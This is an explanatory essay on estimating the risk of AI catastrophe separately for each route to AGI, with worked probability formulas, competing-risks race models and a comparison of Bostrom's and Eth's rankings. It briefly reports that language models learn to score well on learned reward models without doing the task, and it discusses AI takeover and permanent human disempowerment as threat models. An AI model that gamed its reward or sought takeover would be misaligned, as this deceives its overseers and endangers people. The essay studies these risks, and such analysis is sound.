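# Estimating AI Catastrophe Risk by Route to AGI

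## The main routes to AGI and why a risk estimate might depend on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including learning new kinds of work. Several technical methods might produce AGI, and researchers disagree about which will. They also disagree about whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People who estimate this risk tend to give one figure without saying what kind of AGI they have in mind.

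The best-known risk estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. "Future AI advances" covers any kind of AI a respondent might imagine, including a larger chatbot or a simulated brain.

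Individuals' estimates are even harder to compare. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, a figure that made headlines, including the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) give two more estimates: about 50%, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Sometimes the definition of "catastrophe" also differs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than extinction.

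The small print of a risk estimate gives the period, conditions and definitions, but usually not the kind of system assumed, which can matter just as much. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10%. The first is sure that today's language models will become AGI and thinks they have a 10% chance of going catastrophically wrong. The second thinks language models are a dead end, gives a quite different kind of machine a 20% chance of arriving, and thinks humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving it. If language models stalled tomorrow, the first person should worry somewhat less, but the second would have no reason to.

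A *route* is the kind of technical method that produces the first AGI. *Route probability* is the chance that a given route produces the first AGI within the *forecast window*, the period an estimate covers, such as the next 25 years. *Conditional risk* is the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by that route. The *total risk* is the sum, across all routes, of route probability multiplied by conditional risk. A single headline figure should be an estimate of this total.

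### Scaled language models

A scaled language model is a large network that developers train to predict text, then train further with feedback and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means trying actions, scoring the results, and making the high-scoring actions more likely.

Training starts with text prediction, which uses the most data. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. For each of the network's billions of adjustable weights, the program works out whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the penalty, and changes the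 weight in that direction. This procedure is called *gradient descent*. The finished network writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again, which is why such models are called *autoregressive*.

A network at this stage continues a document plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful. So developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the larger r(A) − r(B) is, the more likely people are to prefer answer A to answer B. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, often with a penalty for differing too much from the original text predictor.

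The newest part replaces human preferences with a check for correctness. In mathematics and similar tasks, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a correct answer earns a positive reward and a wrong one earns zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero had to put the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the right one. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it had seen language models find ways to score well on them without doing the task.

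Training scores each answer by comparing its reward with the rewards for other answers to the same problem. Say the model produces eight answers and two are correct. Ignoring rewards for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the two correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the other six less likely, without anyone having to write a model solution. Human preferences are used again to train the finished R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists a last stage that adds learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, after training on checkable tasks has made the reasoning solid.

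Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that AI improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, including letting a model spend more computing power on each answer. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks nearly all of a model's capability still comes from text prediction. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he guesses that an untrained network would produce a hard mathematical proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a text predictor with 0.1%, the same model after training on human feedback with 1%, and after training on checkable tasks with 30%. Text prediction therefore doubles the probability about 156 times, human feedback about 3 times and checkable tasks about 5 times. Byrnes admits the numbers are somewhat made up, but they show how both claims can be true, since the last five doublings are a small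 share of the total yet make a useless tool useful.

This route relies on the idea that existing methods, applied to bigger models and a wider range of tasks, will eventually handle nearly all intellectual work.

### Hybrid search-and-learning systems

A hybrid search-and-learning system plans by searching through possible actions and uses learned predictions to guide the search. Bennett (2025) treats search and approximation as the two foundational tools for building adaptive systems, and the hybrid route relies on both. The standard examples are AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind.

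AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game such as chess and no human games to learn from. Its network looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each legal move, and a value between −1 and 1 for how the game will probably end. Before each move the program runs hundreds of simulations. Each one follows a line of play, at every step taking the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

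where Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for promising moves that the search has neglected and shrinks as it tries them. On reaching a new position the program takes the network's value for it and averages that back along the line. Then it plays, favouring the moves it visited most.

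Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search's visit counts and its value estimates match the actual game results. The search chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating the search, and the next search starts from a better network.

MuZero plans without being given the rules of the game. It learns one function that turns observations into an internal state, another that predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action, and a third that gives move probabilities and values. The search runs entirely on these learned states, which need not resemble a board or a screen as long as the predicted rewards, values and moves are accurate.

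Getting from game-playing systems to AGI would be a large step, because the systems would have to act in the real world. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves at a time and gets a clear result at the end, while someone running a laboratory has no such short list of options and may never get a clear result. MuZero removes one obstacle because it doesn't need a programmer to specify how the environment works, but it still needs a reward.

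### Brain-like learners and brain emulation

A brain-like learner would use the learning principles of the human brain without copying any particular brain. No such system exists yet. The definition comes from Byrnes, who observes that people, alone and in societies, invent languages and sciences from scratch and carry out big projects. Some set of algorithmic tricks in the brain makes this possible, and a brain-like AGI would do the same things using the same tricks. Researchers might copy the tricks from neuroscience or discover them independently.

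As he uses it, the term excludes spiking neural networks, which mimic the electrical pulses of nerve cells, as well as evolutionary search and whole-brain emulation. It also does not imply a machine with human drives. Readers are most likely to miss this last point because "brain-like" sounds like "person-like".

Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes the design in more detail. In his account, the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. The cortex begins more or less blank and learns a model of the world. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution wired in advance, supply the reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. A programmer building such a system would have to supply a reward function for it. Some scientists dispute the neuroscience, and Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker,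 as likely opponents of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, there may be no simple general learning algorithm to find, and this route would be harder.

*Whole brain emulation* is a separate route in which engineers would scan one person's brain, map its cells and connections, and run the result as software. They would need extraordinary microscopes and a good account of how single neurons behave, but they would not need to understand how the brain learns. An emulation should also start with the original person's memories and attachments, which a brain-like learner would lack.

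### Non-gradient methods and the unknown

A non-gradient method builds AI without relying on gradient descent. Evolutionary search is the oldest idea in this group. A program creates a population of candidate systems, tests them all, discards the worst, makes altered copies of the best, and repeats. It doesn't need to calculate how to adjust each weight, so it can work on designs for which that calculation is impossible, but it needs a huge number of trials. Biological evolution produced general intelligence this way, though it took hundreds of millions of years from the first nervous systems, and nobody knows how much luck was involved. Engineers could go faster by testing for intelligence directly and shortening lifetimes, but they would still need an environment in which general intelligence scores better than narrow shortcuts.

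Symbolic systems take the opposite approach, in which people write down the forms of knowledge and the rules of inference. NARS, one of the architectures Bennett compares, records how much evidence supports each statement, so it can reason with too little knowledge and revise its conclusions later. Hyperon, another of these architectures, combines symbolic knowledge with learned networks, so it is only partly symbolic.

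The last route is a catch-all for methods nobody has yet proposed. A forecaster in 2010 who left it out would have had no category for the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all large language models use.

### What exactly a critique rejects

A *critique* here is an argument that a given route will not reach AGI. The usual one is that language models will never get there, which can mean different things depending on which ingredient the critic blames. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the ingredients as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, transformers from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022, and models that reason at length before answering from 2024. If today's models are on the wrong branch, the next question is how far back the right one splits off.

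| The critic rejects | The critic can still expect AGI from |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive language models | Models that produce text in some other way, hybrids, brain-like learners, non-gradient methods |
| Transformers | Networks with a different design, whether they learn from text or from something else |
| Deep learning as the main engine | Systems in which deep networks are one component among others, such as symbolic reasoning |
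| All gradient-trained networks | Evolutionary search, symbolic systems, whole brain emulation |

The nesting is a little rough, since a network that is not a transformer can also generate text one token at a time. But in general, a flaw in a more basic method rules out more routes. AlphaZero and MuZero both depend on deep networks and gradient descent, so anyone who thinks gradient training can never produce general intelligence must also rule out hybrids of that kind. Brain-like systems would certainly learn, but they are hard to place because it is unsettled whether the brain's learning rule amounts to gradient descent.

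Two prominent sceptics of language models expect different routes to AGI. On the essay's reading, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning, but not from language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects a combination of deep learning with something else. Both would therefore shift probability away from language models, but to different routes. A critic's *successor forecast* is what they expect instead, whether that is another route or no AGI within the forecast window.

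### Where the routes overlap

The routes to AGI can overlap. Suppose a company has a language model search through thousands of possible plans, uses a learned evaluator to pick among them, and lets the model's weights keep changing as it works. This system could count as a scaled language model, because most of what it knows came from text. It also fits the definition of a hybrid, and it learns continually on the job, as Byrnes expects brain-like systems to do. Brain-like learners and hybrids overlap too. Byrnes places his future AGI in the same broad family as MuZero and expects its safety profile to be closer to MuZero's than to a language model's, though he thinks it is not exactly like either.

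The choice of label matters because each route is given a probability. A forecaster who thinks the composite machine has a 30% chance of being the first AGI must assign that 30% to a route, along with the machine's conditional risk. Counting it under both routes would inflate the total. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen can still publish very different route probabilities if one classifies machines by ancestry and the other by behaviour.

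A sensible rule is to classify a system by the source of most of its abilities, and to state that rule before giving any numbers. Even then, the classification can change as training methods change. Byrnes says his rule of thumb that language models get their abilities mainly from imitating text might stop being true if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks grows large enough. A system could then still be called a "language model", but the name would no longer indicate where most of its abilities came from.

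### Four features that could change the risk

The route to AGI affects conditional risk only through what the machine is like and how it arrives. Arguments on every side rely mostly on four features.

Routes to AGI differ in where the system's goals would come from. Byrnes suggests asking why an AI produced a particular skilful output. He says a current language model does so almost entirely because a person would have written something like it in similar circumstances. A brain-like AGI, he says, would produce the output to serve a plan, which it would want to carry out because of its past and present rewards. He draws alarming conclusions from this difference, but one can accept the distinction without accepting those conclusions. An emulation would inherit a person's motives, while evolutionary search would keep whatever motives happened to score well.

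The routes differ in how easily people can read a system's reasoning. A language model can work through a problem in ordinary words before it answers, but reading those words helps only to the extent that they reflect what the network is computing. MuZero plans in internal states that people can't read. Symbolic systems work with explicit statements, which people can read unless there are too many. Byrnes objects to relying on tools for inspecting networks when a system keeps learning, because any analysis goes out of date as the system changes, and a firm that keeps pausing its AI to inspect it may lose to one that doesn't.

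**The computing power a route needs** determines who can build AGI. Developers of language models have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a government can find a building that draws as much power as a city. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so general intelligence does not in principle need such a building. A route that got close to the brain's efficiency would make it possible for small groups to build AGI. That could weaken the hold of a few large companies, but it would make any rule about AGI much harder to enforce.

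The route to AGI may affect how suddenly it arrives. Gradual progress lets people see failures in weak systems before they meet them in strong ones. A new method might give less warning, partly because of the old method's success. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, most of them spent scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a laboratory that found a better algorithm in 2030 could run it at full size almost at once.

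## How route probabilities and conditional risks combine

A forecaster who has given every route a probability and a conditional risk can find the total risk with one formula:

total risk = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ + p₀r₀

Here pᵢ is the probability of route i and rᵢ is its conditional risk. The last term covers the case in which no AGI arrives within the window. The probabilities pᵢ, including p₀, must add up to 1.

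This is a weighted average, and it works for any risk that differs between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the rule "mixing", and its figures for American deaths in 2000 illustrate it. About 6% of Americans were 75 or older, and 8.2% of them died that year, compared with roughly 0.4% of everyone else. Weighting the two rates by group size gives 0.87%, the death rate for the whole population.

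The sum is correct only if the routes don't overlap and together cover every way AGI could be built. Defining each route by the *first* AGI prevents overlap, because only one method can be first even if language models and brain-like learners both eventually reach AGI. The catch-all route covers any method not listed. It also needs a conditional risk, which is hard to estimate because nobody can inspect a method that doesn't exist.

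An AI system that falls short of AGI might still cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a weapon, so r₀ need not be zero and the p₀ term can't simply be dropped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) handles a similar term. It divides existential risk into outcomes that involve a specified AI catastrophe and outcomes that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of power, and it allows an analyst to omit the second group only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. The calculations below assume that r₀ is zero. This favours anyone who argues that AGI is far away, because it treats a world without AGI as safe from AI catastrophe.

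*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula with the same structure:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

In this formula, p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, p₂ is the probability that it takes over, and p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities for two ways the takeover could end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting between these two paths. The paths differ in what goes wrong after the AI arrives, but a single p₁ covers every kind of AI. Splitting p₁ by route gives the sum used here.

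The following forecast is invented, as are all the risk figures in the rest of the section.

| Route | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled language models | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.0675 |
| Hybrid search-and-learning systems | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| Brain-like learners | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0500 |
| Non-gradient methods and brain emulation | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.0080 |
| Catch-all | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.0320 |
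| No AGI within the window | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1875 |

This forecaster's total risk is about 19%. If AGI arrives, the risk is 0.1875 / 0.75, or 25%, so it is worth checking whether a published figure is conditional on AGI. Language models account for 60% of the probability of AGI but only 36% of the risk. Brain-like learners are less than a quarter as likely as language models to reach AGI first, yet they contribute nearly three-quarters as much risk.

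### Moving probability away from language models

Suppose a critique persuades this forecaster to take probability d away from language models, whose conditional risk is r_L. The language-model contribution falls by d × r_L. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the displaced probability has to go somewhere. If a share s₁ of it goes to a destination with conditional risk r₁, that destination's contribution rises by d × s₁ × r₁, and likewise for the others. Adding up the gains and subtracting the loss gives

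change in total risk = d × (r̄ − r_L)

where r̄ = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … is the average conditional risk of the places the probability goes to, weighted by how much each receives. "No AGI within the window" counts as one of those places, with a risk of zero. The total falls only if r̄ is lower than r_L.

Taking 0.30 away from language models in the table above can therefore have quite different results.

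| Where the 0.30 goes | r̄ | Change | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to no AGI | 0 | −0.045 | 0.143 |
| Half to no AGI, half to brain-like learners | 0.25 | +0.030 | 0.218 |
| To every other row, in proportion to its probability | 0.218 | +0.020 | 0.208 |
| All to brain-like learners | 0.50 | +0.105 | 0.293 |

For a given set of destinations, a more convincing argument against language models increases d and therefore the size of the change, but whether the total risk rises or falls depends only on r̄ and r_L. Two people could agree that language models have stalled, agree on every conditional risk, and still disagree about whether this raises or lowers the total, because one expects a long wait for AGI and the other expects a better algorithm in five years.

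A riskier successor can also cancel out the reduction in risk, even if it probably won't arrive. Suppose all the displaced probability goes either to "no AGI" or to a single successor with conditional risk r_B. The total then falls only if the share going to "no AGI" is above 1 − r_L/r_B. If r_L is 0.15 and r_B is 0.50, that threshold is 70%. A critic who thinks there is a 40% chance that brain-like learners fill the gap within the window has therefore raised the total, even though they think the most likely result is no AGI.

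Doubt about language models can also lower the total risk. If a forecaster puts r_L at 0.60 and every other conditional risk at 0.50 or below, moving probability from language models to any other route reduces the total.

### When the conditional risks change too

The formula changes the route probabilities and assumes that the conditional risks stay the same. This assumption is substantive, and philosophers of probability have studied it closely under the name Jeffrey's rule.

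The textbook way to learn from evidence is to become certain of some statement E and replace every probability with its old value conditional on E. A critique of language models rarely makes anyone certain of anything, but it might lower their probability for that route from 45% to 15%. Richard Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* illustrates this kind of learning with an example from the statisticians Diaconis and Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare, read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you consider the two about equally likely. After hearing the voice, you are about 90% sure it is Gielgud. You had a good reason to change your mind, but you couldn't write down exactly what you heard that convinced you, so there is no statement E to be certain of.

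You also think it very likely that the reader loved Vivien Leigh if he is Olivier, and unlikely if he is Gielgud. The voice doesn't affect either judgement, so your new probability that he loved her is the average of the same two conditional probabilities, using the new weights. If the conditional probabilities are 0.9 for Olivier and 0.1 for Gielgud (Jeffrey gives no figures), the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

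In general, for exclusive possibilities E₁ to Eₙ that cover every case, Jeffrey's rule is

new P(H) = new P(E₁) × old P(H | E₁) + … + new P(Eₙ) × old P(H | Eₙ)

If H is catastrophe and the Es are the routes plus "no AGI", this rule is the total-risk formula with updated route probabilities. It is correct exactly when the conditional probabilities P(H | Eᵢ) are the same after the update as before. Jeffrey calls this condition *rigidity* and says the rule has no justification where rigidity fails. Carl Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, says a person adopts rigidity after judging that the new evidence has not disturbed the old conditional probabilities. The forecaster therefore has to judge, for each critique, whether it changes any P(H | Eᵢ).

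Rigidity is most plausible when the critique comes without reasons. If an expert you trust tells you only that she gives language models a 15% chance of leading to AGI, you have learned little about how dangerous a brain-like learner would be. Rigidity is less plausible if she gives her reasons, because whatever explains why language models fall short may also affect how safe they are.

The critique that imitating human text can't produce AGI, however large the network, can change the language-model route's conditional risk as well as its probability. In the table, this route had a probability of 0.45 and a conditional risk of 0.15. Suppose the forecaster reached that risk by considering two versions. One gets most of its abilities from imitating text, with a probability of 0.36 and a conditional risk of 0.10. The other gets most of its abilities from very heavy reinforcement learning, with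 a probability of 0.09 and a conditional risk of 0.35. Weighted by probability, the two risks average 0.15. In response to the critique, the forecaster lowers the probability of the imitative version by 0.30, to 0.06, and leaves the other at 0.09. The conditional risk for the whole route then rises from 0.15 to 0.25, because the more dangerous version now accounts for most of the remaining probability.

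If three-quarters of the displaced probability goes to "no AGI" and a quarter to brain-like learners, r̄ is 0.125. The formula predicts a change of 0.30 × (0.125 − 0.15), a fall of 0.0075. In fact the imitative version gives up only 0.03 of risk while brain-like learners gain 0.0375, so the total *rises* by 0.0075. The full formula needs another term:

change in total risk = d × (r̄ − r_L) + the sum over all routes of (new probability × change in conditional risk)

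In this case the extra term is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, enough to reverse the sign.

One repair is to split the language-model route in two, since the risk stayed fixed within each version. Jeffrey points out that splitting always works if taken far enough, because the condition holds automatically once each possibility settles every question of interest, including whether there is a catastrophe. But he says that using the rule then amounts to starting over. A forecaster can manage a table with two kinds of language model, but splitting the route into two hundred kinds would replace one hard question with two hundred.

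Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that rigidity can fail whenever a change of belief gives grounds for changing conditional beliefs, and concludes that updating rules are tools of judgement rather than valid rules of inference. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the requirement that people minimise the inaccuracy of their beliefs. They find that Jeffrey's rule violates this requirement unless one assumes rigidity, and derive a different rule that doesn't need that assumption. Bradley's conclusion is probably more useful to a forecaster faced with a critique whose reasons bear directly on danger, because no rule can supply the new conditional risks unless the forecaster reconsiders how dangerous the machines would be.

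Delaying AGI can also change how dangerous it is when it arrives. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that with more computing hardware, builders need less understanding of what they are making, small projects have a better chance of succeeding, and people have less time to respond once machine intelligence arrives. (*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the chapter.) If hardware keeps improving while researchers look for a replacement for language models, the replacement may be more dangerous than the same design would have been today. But a delay also gives safety researchers longer to work. A critique of language models that pushes the expected arrival of AGI back by twenty years therefore also changes the estimates of the other conditional risks.

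### Routes as a race

So far the forecaster has assumed where the displaced probability goes. It would be better to derive this, and a simple way is to model which route reaches AGI first.

Medical statisticians have a theory for this, called *competing risks*. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes a patient who begins in one state and can leave it by either of two exits, such as the disease under study or another cause of death. Each exit has a *hazard*, the rate at which patients still in the starting state leave by it. The hazards add up to a total hazard, and the chance of leaving by one exit depends on all of them, as *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* explains. Researchers estimating a woman's lifetime chance of breast cancer must therefore also estimate her chance of dying of something else first, as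 *Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence* points out about a Canadian screening study.

In the AGI version, the world starts without AGI and can reach it by only two routes, language models and brain-like learners. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI arrives through language models at a constant rate of 6% a year and through brain-like learners at 2% a year, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.15 if it comes from language models and 0.50 if it comes from brain-like learners.

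The combined rate is 0.08 a year, so the chance of still having no AGI after t years is e^(−0.08t). After 25 years that is e^(−2), or 0.135, which leaves a probability of 0.865 that some AGI has arrived. Language models account for 0.06 of the combined 0.08, so they come first in three-quarters of those cases:

language models first: 0.75 × 0.865 = 0.649

brain-like learners first: 0.25 × 0.865 = 0.216

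total risk: 0.649 × 0.15 + 0.216 × 0.50 = 0.097 + 0.108 = 0.205

If language models can't reach AGI at all, only the 2% rate remains, so the chance of no AGI after 25 years is e^(−0.5), or 0.607. Brain-like learners then arrive with probability 0.393, and the total risk is 0.393 × 0.50 = 0.197, very slightly lower than when language models can also reach AGI.

Over 50 years, the same calculation gives a different result. With both routes open, the chance of no AGI is e^(−4), or 0.018. Language models come first with probability 0.736 and brain-like learners with probability 0.245, for a total risk of 0.110 + 0.123 = 0.233. With language models removed, the chance of no AGI is e^(−1), or 0.368, so brain-like learners arrive with probability 0.632 and the total risk is 0.316, more than a third higher than with both routes open.

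| Window | Total risk, both routes | Total risk, language models removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| 25 years | 0.205 | 0.197 |
| 50 years | 0.233 | 0.316 |
| 100 years | 0.237 | 0.432 |

The totals cross at a window of about 27 years. Only the length of the window changes between the rows, so it accounts for the whole reversal. Removing language models delays AGI, but it also ensures that any AGI that does arrive is the more dangerous, brain-like kind. A short window ends before most brain-like learners would arrive, so removing language models lowers the total risk. As the window lengthens, the delay matters less, and the comparison eventually depends only on the risk from AGI once it arrives, which averages about 0.24 with language models and is 0.50 without them.

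The displaced-probability formula gives the same explanation. At 25 years, the probability assigned to language models falls by 0.649, of which 0.471 goes to "no AGI". This 73% share is just above the 70% needed to lower the total. At 50 years, the share is only 47%.

"No AGI within the window" does not imply safety. In this example, brain-like learners always arrive eventually, so the 25-year total of 0.197 leaves out another 0.303 of risk that falls later. Whether that later risk matters depends partly on the estimate's purpose. A government might reasonably ignore it when planning the next two decades, but anyone asking whether humanity will survive has to include it.

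Finding out that language models *did not* reach AGI first is different from finding out that they *cannot* reach it. In the 25-year example, the total risk is 0.197 if language models cannot reach AGI. Deleting their row from the table and scaling up the others until they add to 1 gives 0.308, because it turns 0.216 for brain-like learners and 0.135 for no AGI into 0.615 and 0.385. These scaled-up figures are the probabilities given that 25 years passed and language models did not get there first. That condition favors histories in which brain-like learners arrived early. If language models had been incapable all along, the slow histories would count as well, including those in which a language model would have reached AGI in year ten and the brain-like learner wouldn't have appeared until year sixty.

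A partial critique can also have a different effect from a complete one. Cutting the language-model rate from 6% to 3% raises the 25-year total from 0.205 to 0.207, but cutting it to zero lowers the total to 0.197. The differences are tiny, but they show that in a race, where the displaced probability goes depends on how much is displaced.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption that brain-like learners keep arriving at 2% a year after language models drop out. Medical statisticians distrust calculations of this kind. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* says that interpreting them as the chance of dying from one cause in a world without the others requires the causes to be independent, which is not a reasonable assumption in many situations. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* goes further and argues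 that imagining the competing events gone is often neither sensible nor informative.

Research routes are not independent, since they share people, money and chips. If language models failed, the data centres and some of the researchers would move to brain-like learners. If this raised the brain-like rate from 2% to just over 2.1%, it would cancel the 25-year fall in total risk. Doubling the rate to 4% would bring the total to 0.316, since doubling the rate has the same effect as doubling the window. But failure might also frighten investors away from AI altogether. If the rate dropped to 1%, the 25-year total would be 0.111. Failure would also slow work on the brain-like learner if language models had been helping to design it.

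The result also depends on holding the conditional risks fixed. Within the 50-year window, AGI arrives after about 12 years on average with both routes open, and after about 21 years with language models removed. If the extra nine years of preparation brought the risk from brain-like learners below about 0.37, removing language models would lower the total risk even over 50 years. If hardware accumulating over those years raised the risk from brain-like learners instead, as Bostrom fears, the total would rise by more than the table shows.

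### When one AGI builds the next

Another kind of AGI could follow the first. If the first is a language model, it might design a brain-like learner within a few years, as Byrnes expects, and humanity would then have to survive the risks from both.

Let a be the chance that the language-model AGI causes a catastrophe itself, and b the chance that its successor does, given that humanity survived the language model. Humanity survives both with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so

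two-step risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The formula doesn't require the two dangers to be independent, because b is the risk from the second danger given survival of the first. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.50, the two-step risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.575. This is higher than the 0.50 risk of building the brain-like learner directly, because the extra step adds a danger without removing any.

The detour is only worthwhile if the language-model AGI makes the next step safer. Setting the two-step risk equal to 0.50 gives 1 − b = 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.588, so b must fall below about 0.41. In general, if the direct risk is c, the two-step route is safer when

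b < (c − a) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.05, b would only have to fall from 0.50 to 0.47. With a = 0.30, it would have to fall below 0.29. Once a reaches 0.50, no reduction in b is enough. A 15% chance of disaster from the language model is worth accepting if the model can remove about a fifth of the danger from its successor. That seems a modest requirement for an AGI, but it depends on people being able to trust its advice.

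The AGI could also help by making a successor unnecessary or by helping governments prevent one from being built. If the probability that someone builds the successor is k, then k × b replaces b in the formula. Even if the successor is just as dangerous, with b at 0.50, the two-step route is still safer than the direct one when k is below about 0.82.

Bostrom considers a similar pair of steps, whole brain emulation followed by artificial superintelligence. He gives several reasons why the second step might become easier. Emulated people would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and control is probably easier when the gap in ability between controller and AI is smaller. The group that built the emulations might also have a long enough lead to develop AI without much disturbance from rivals. These reasons could also apply to a well-behaved language-model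 AGI. Even so, he concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once the second is included.

Two-step routes also affect the original sum. Because a route is defined by the first AGI, the conditional risk for language models has to include the risk from whatever their AGI goes on to build. In the race example, 0.15 was the whole of that risk. Suppose instead that 0.15 is only a, the danger from the language model itself. Over 50 years, removing language models raises the total risk only if their full conditional risk is below about 0.26. With a at 0.15, the successor must therefore add a risk of less than about 0.13. This limit is much stricter than 0.41 because the 0.41 threshold was for comparing the detour with a brain-like learner that is certain to arrive, whereas without language models there is a 37% chance that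 it doesn't arrive within 50 years.

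## Published models that separate the routes

The risk figures in the worked examples above are invented, and published work supplies few real ones. Several researchers have ranked kinds of AGI by danger, and others have modelled which kind will come first. Most produced only a ranking or a diagram, but a diagram can still show which of a forecaster's beliefs should change together.

### Ranking the routes by danger

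Nick Bostrom compared several paths in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, summarises that comparison, disputes part of it, and considers three routes. Programmers might devise the algorithms themselves (*de novo* AGI), borrow key features of the brain's architecture (*neuromorphic* AGI), or emulate one person's whole brain.

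Eth reports that Bostrom ranks neuromorphic AGI as the least safe of the three routes, and Eth agrees. A design taken from the brain is messy, which makes it harder to align with the values its builders choose. An emulation may be even messier, but it would have compassion and other human values, at least if the person scanned had them. Neuromorphic AGI would lack those values. Eth draws this as a J-curve of expected safety against similarity to the brain. Safety falls as designs take on more of the brain's messiness, then rises steeply as they approach a full copy. The curve is a sketch without units.

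The two disagree about which of the other routes should come first. Bostrom, as Eth reads him, leans towards de novo AGI because it is ultimately the most powerful kind and would probably come eventually. Starting with emulations would therefore add the danger of a second transition.

Eth would prefer that emulation come first. He thinks small errors in an emulation might be tolerable, because brains withstand small disturbances. He also thinks psychologists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies. The first emulation would be about as intelligent as a person, and none of the seven billion people with that level of intelligence has managed a takeover. Improving an emulation would be slow because the brain's design is tangled, so there would be time to stop a dangerous one.

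He concedes that most of the danger lies in the later step to de novo AGI, but he expects emulated people to handle that step better than biological people would. The public would probably want clever and ethical people uploaded, and with enough hardware they could think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do. They could also give an AI far more feedback about human values in the same number of months. In the two-step formula, Eth claims that the first danger, *a*, is small and that surviving it greatly reduces the second, *b*.

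Eth discusses an objection drawn from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy run by emulations. Employers there copy whichever emulations are most profitable, so an early preference for ethical people might not last. Competition would be fiercer than today, and firms racing to build de novo AGI might treat safeguards as optional. Hanson also expects emulated workers to be more careful, more law-abiding and better prepared for disasters, which would help. Eth leaves open whether such an economy would form before somebody built another kind of AGI.

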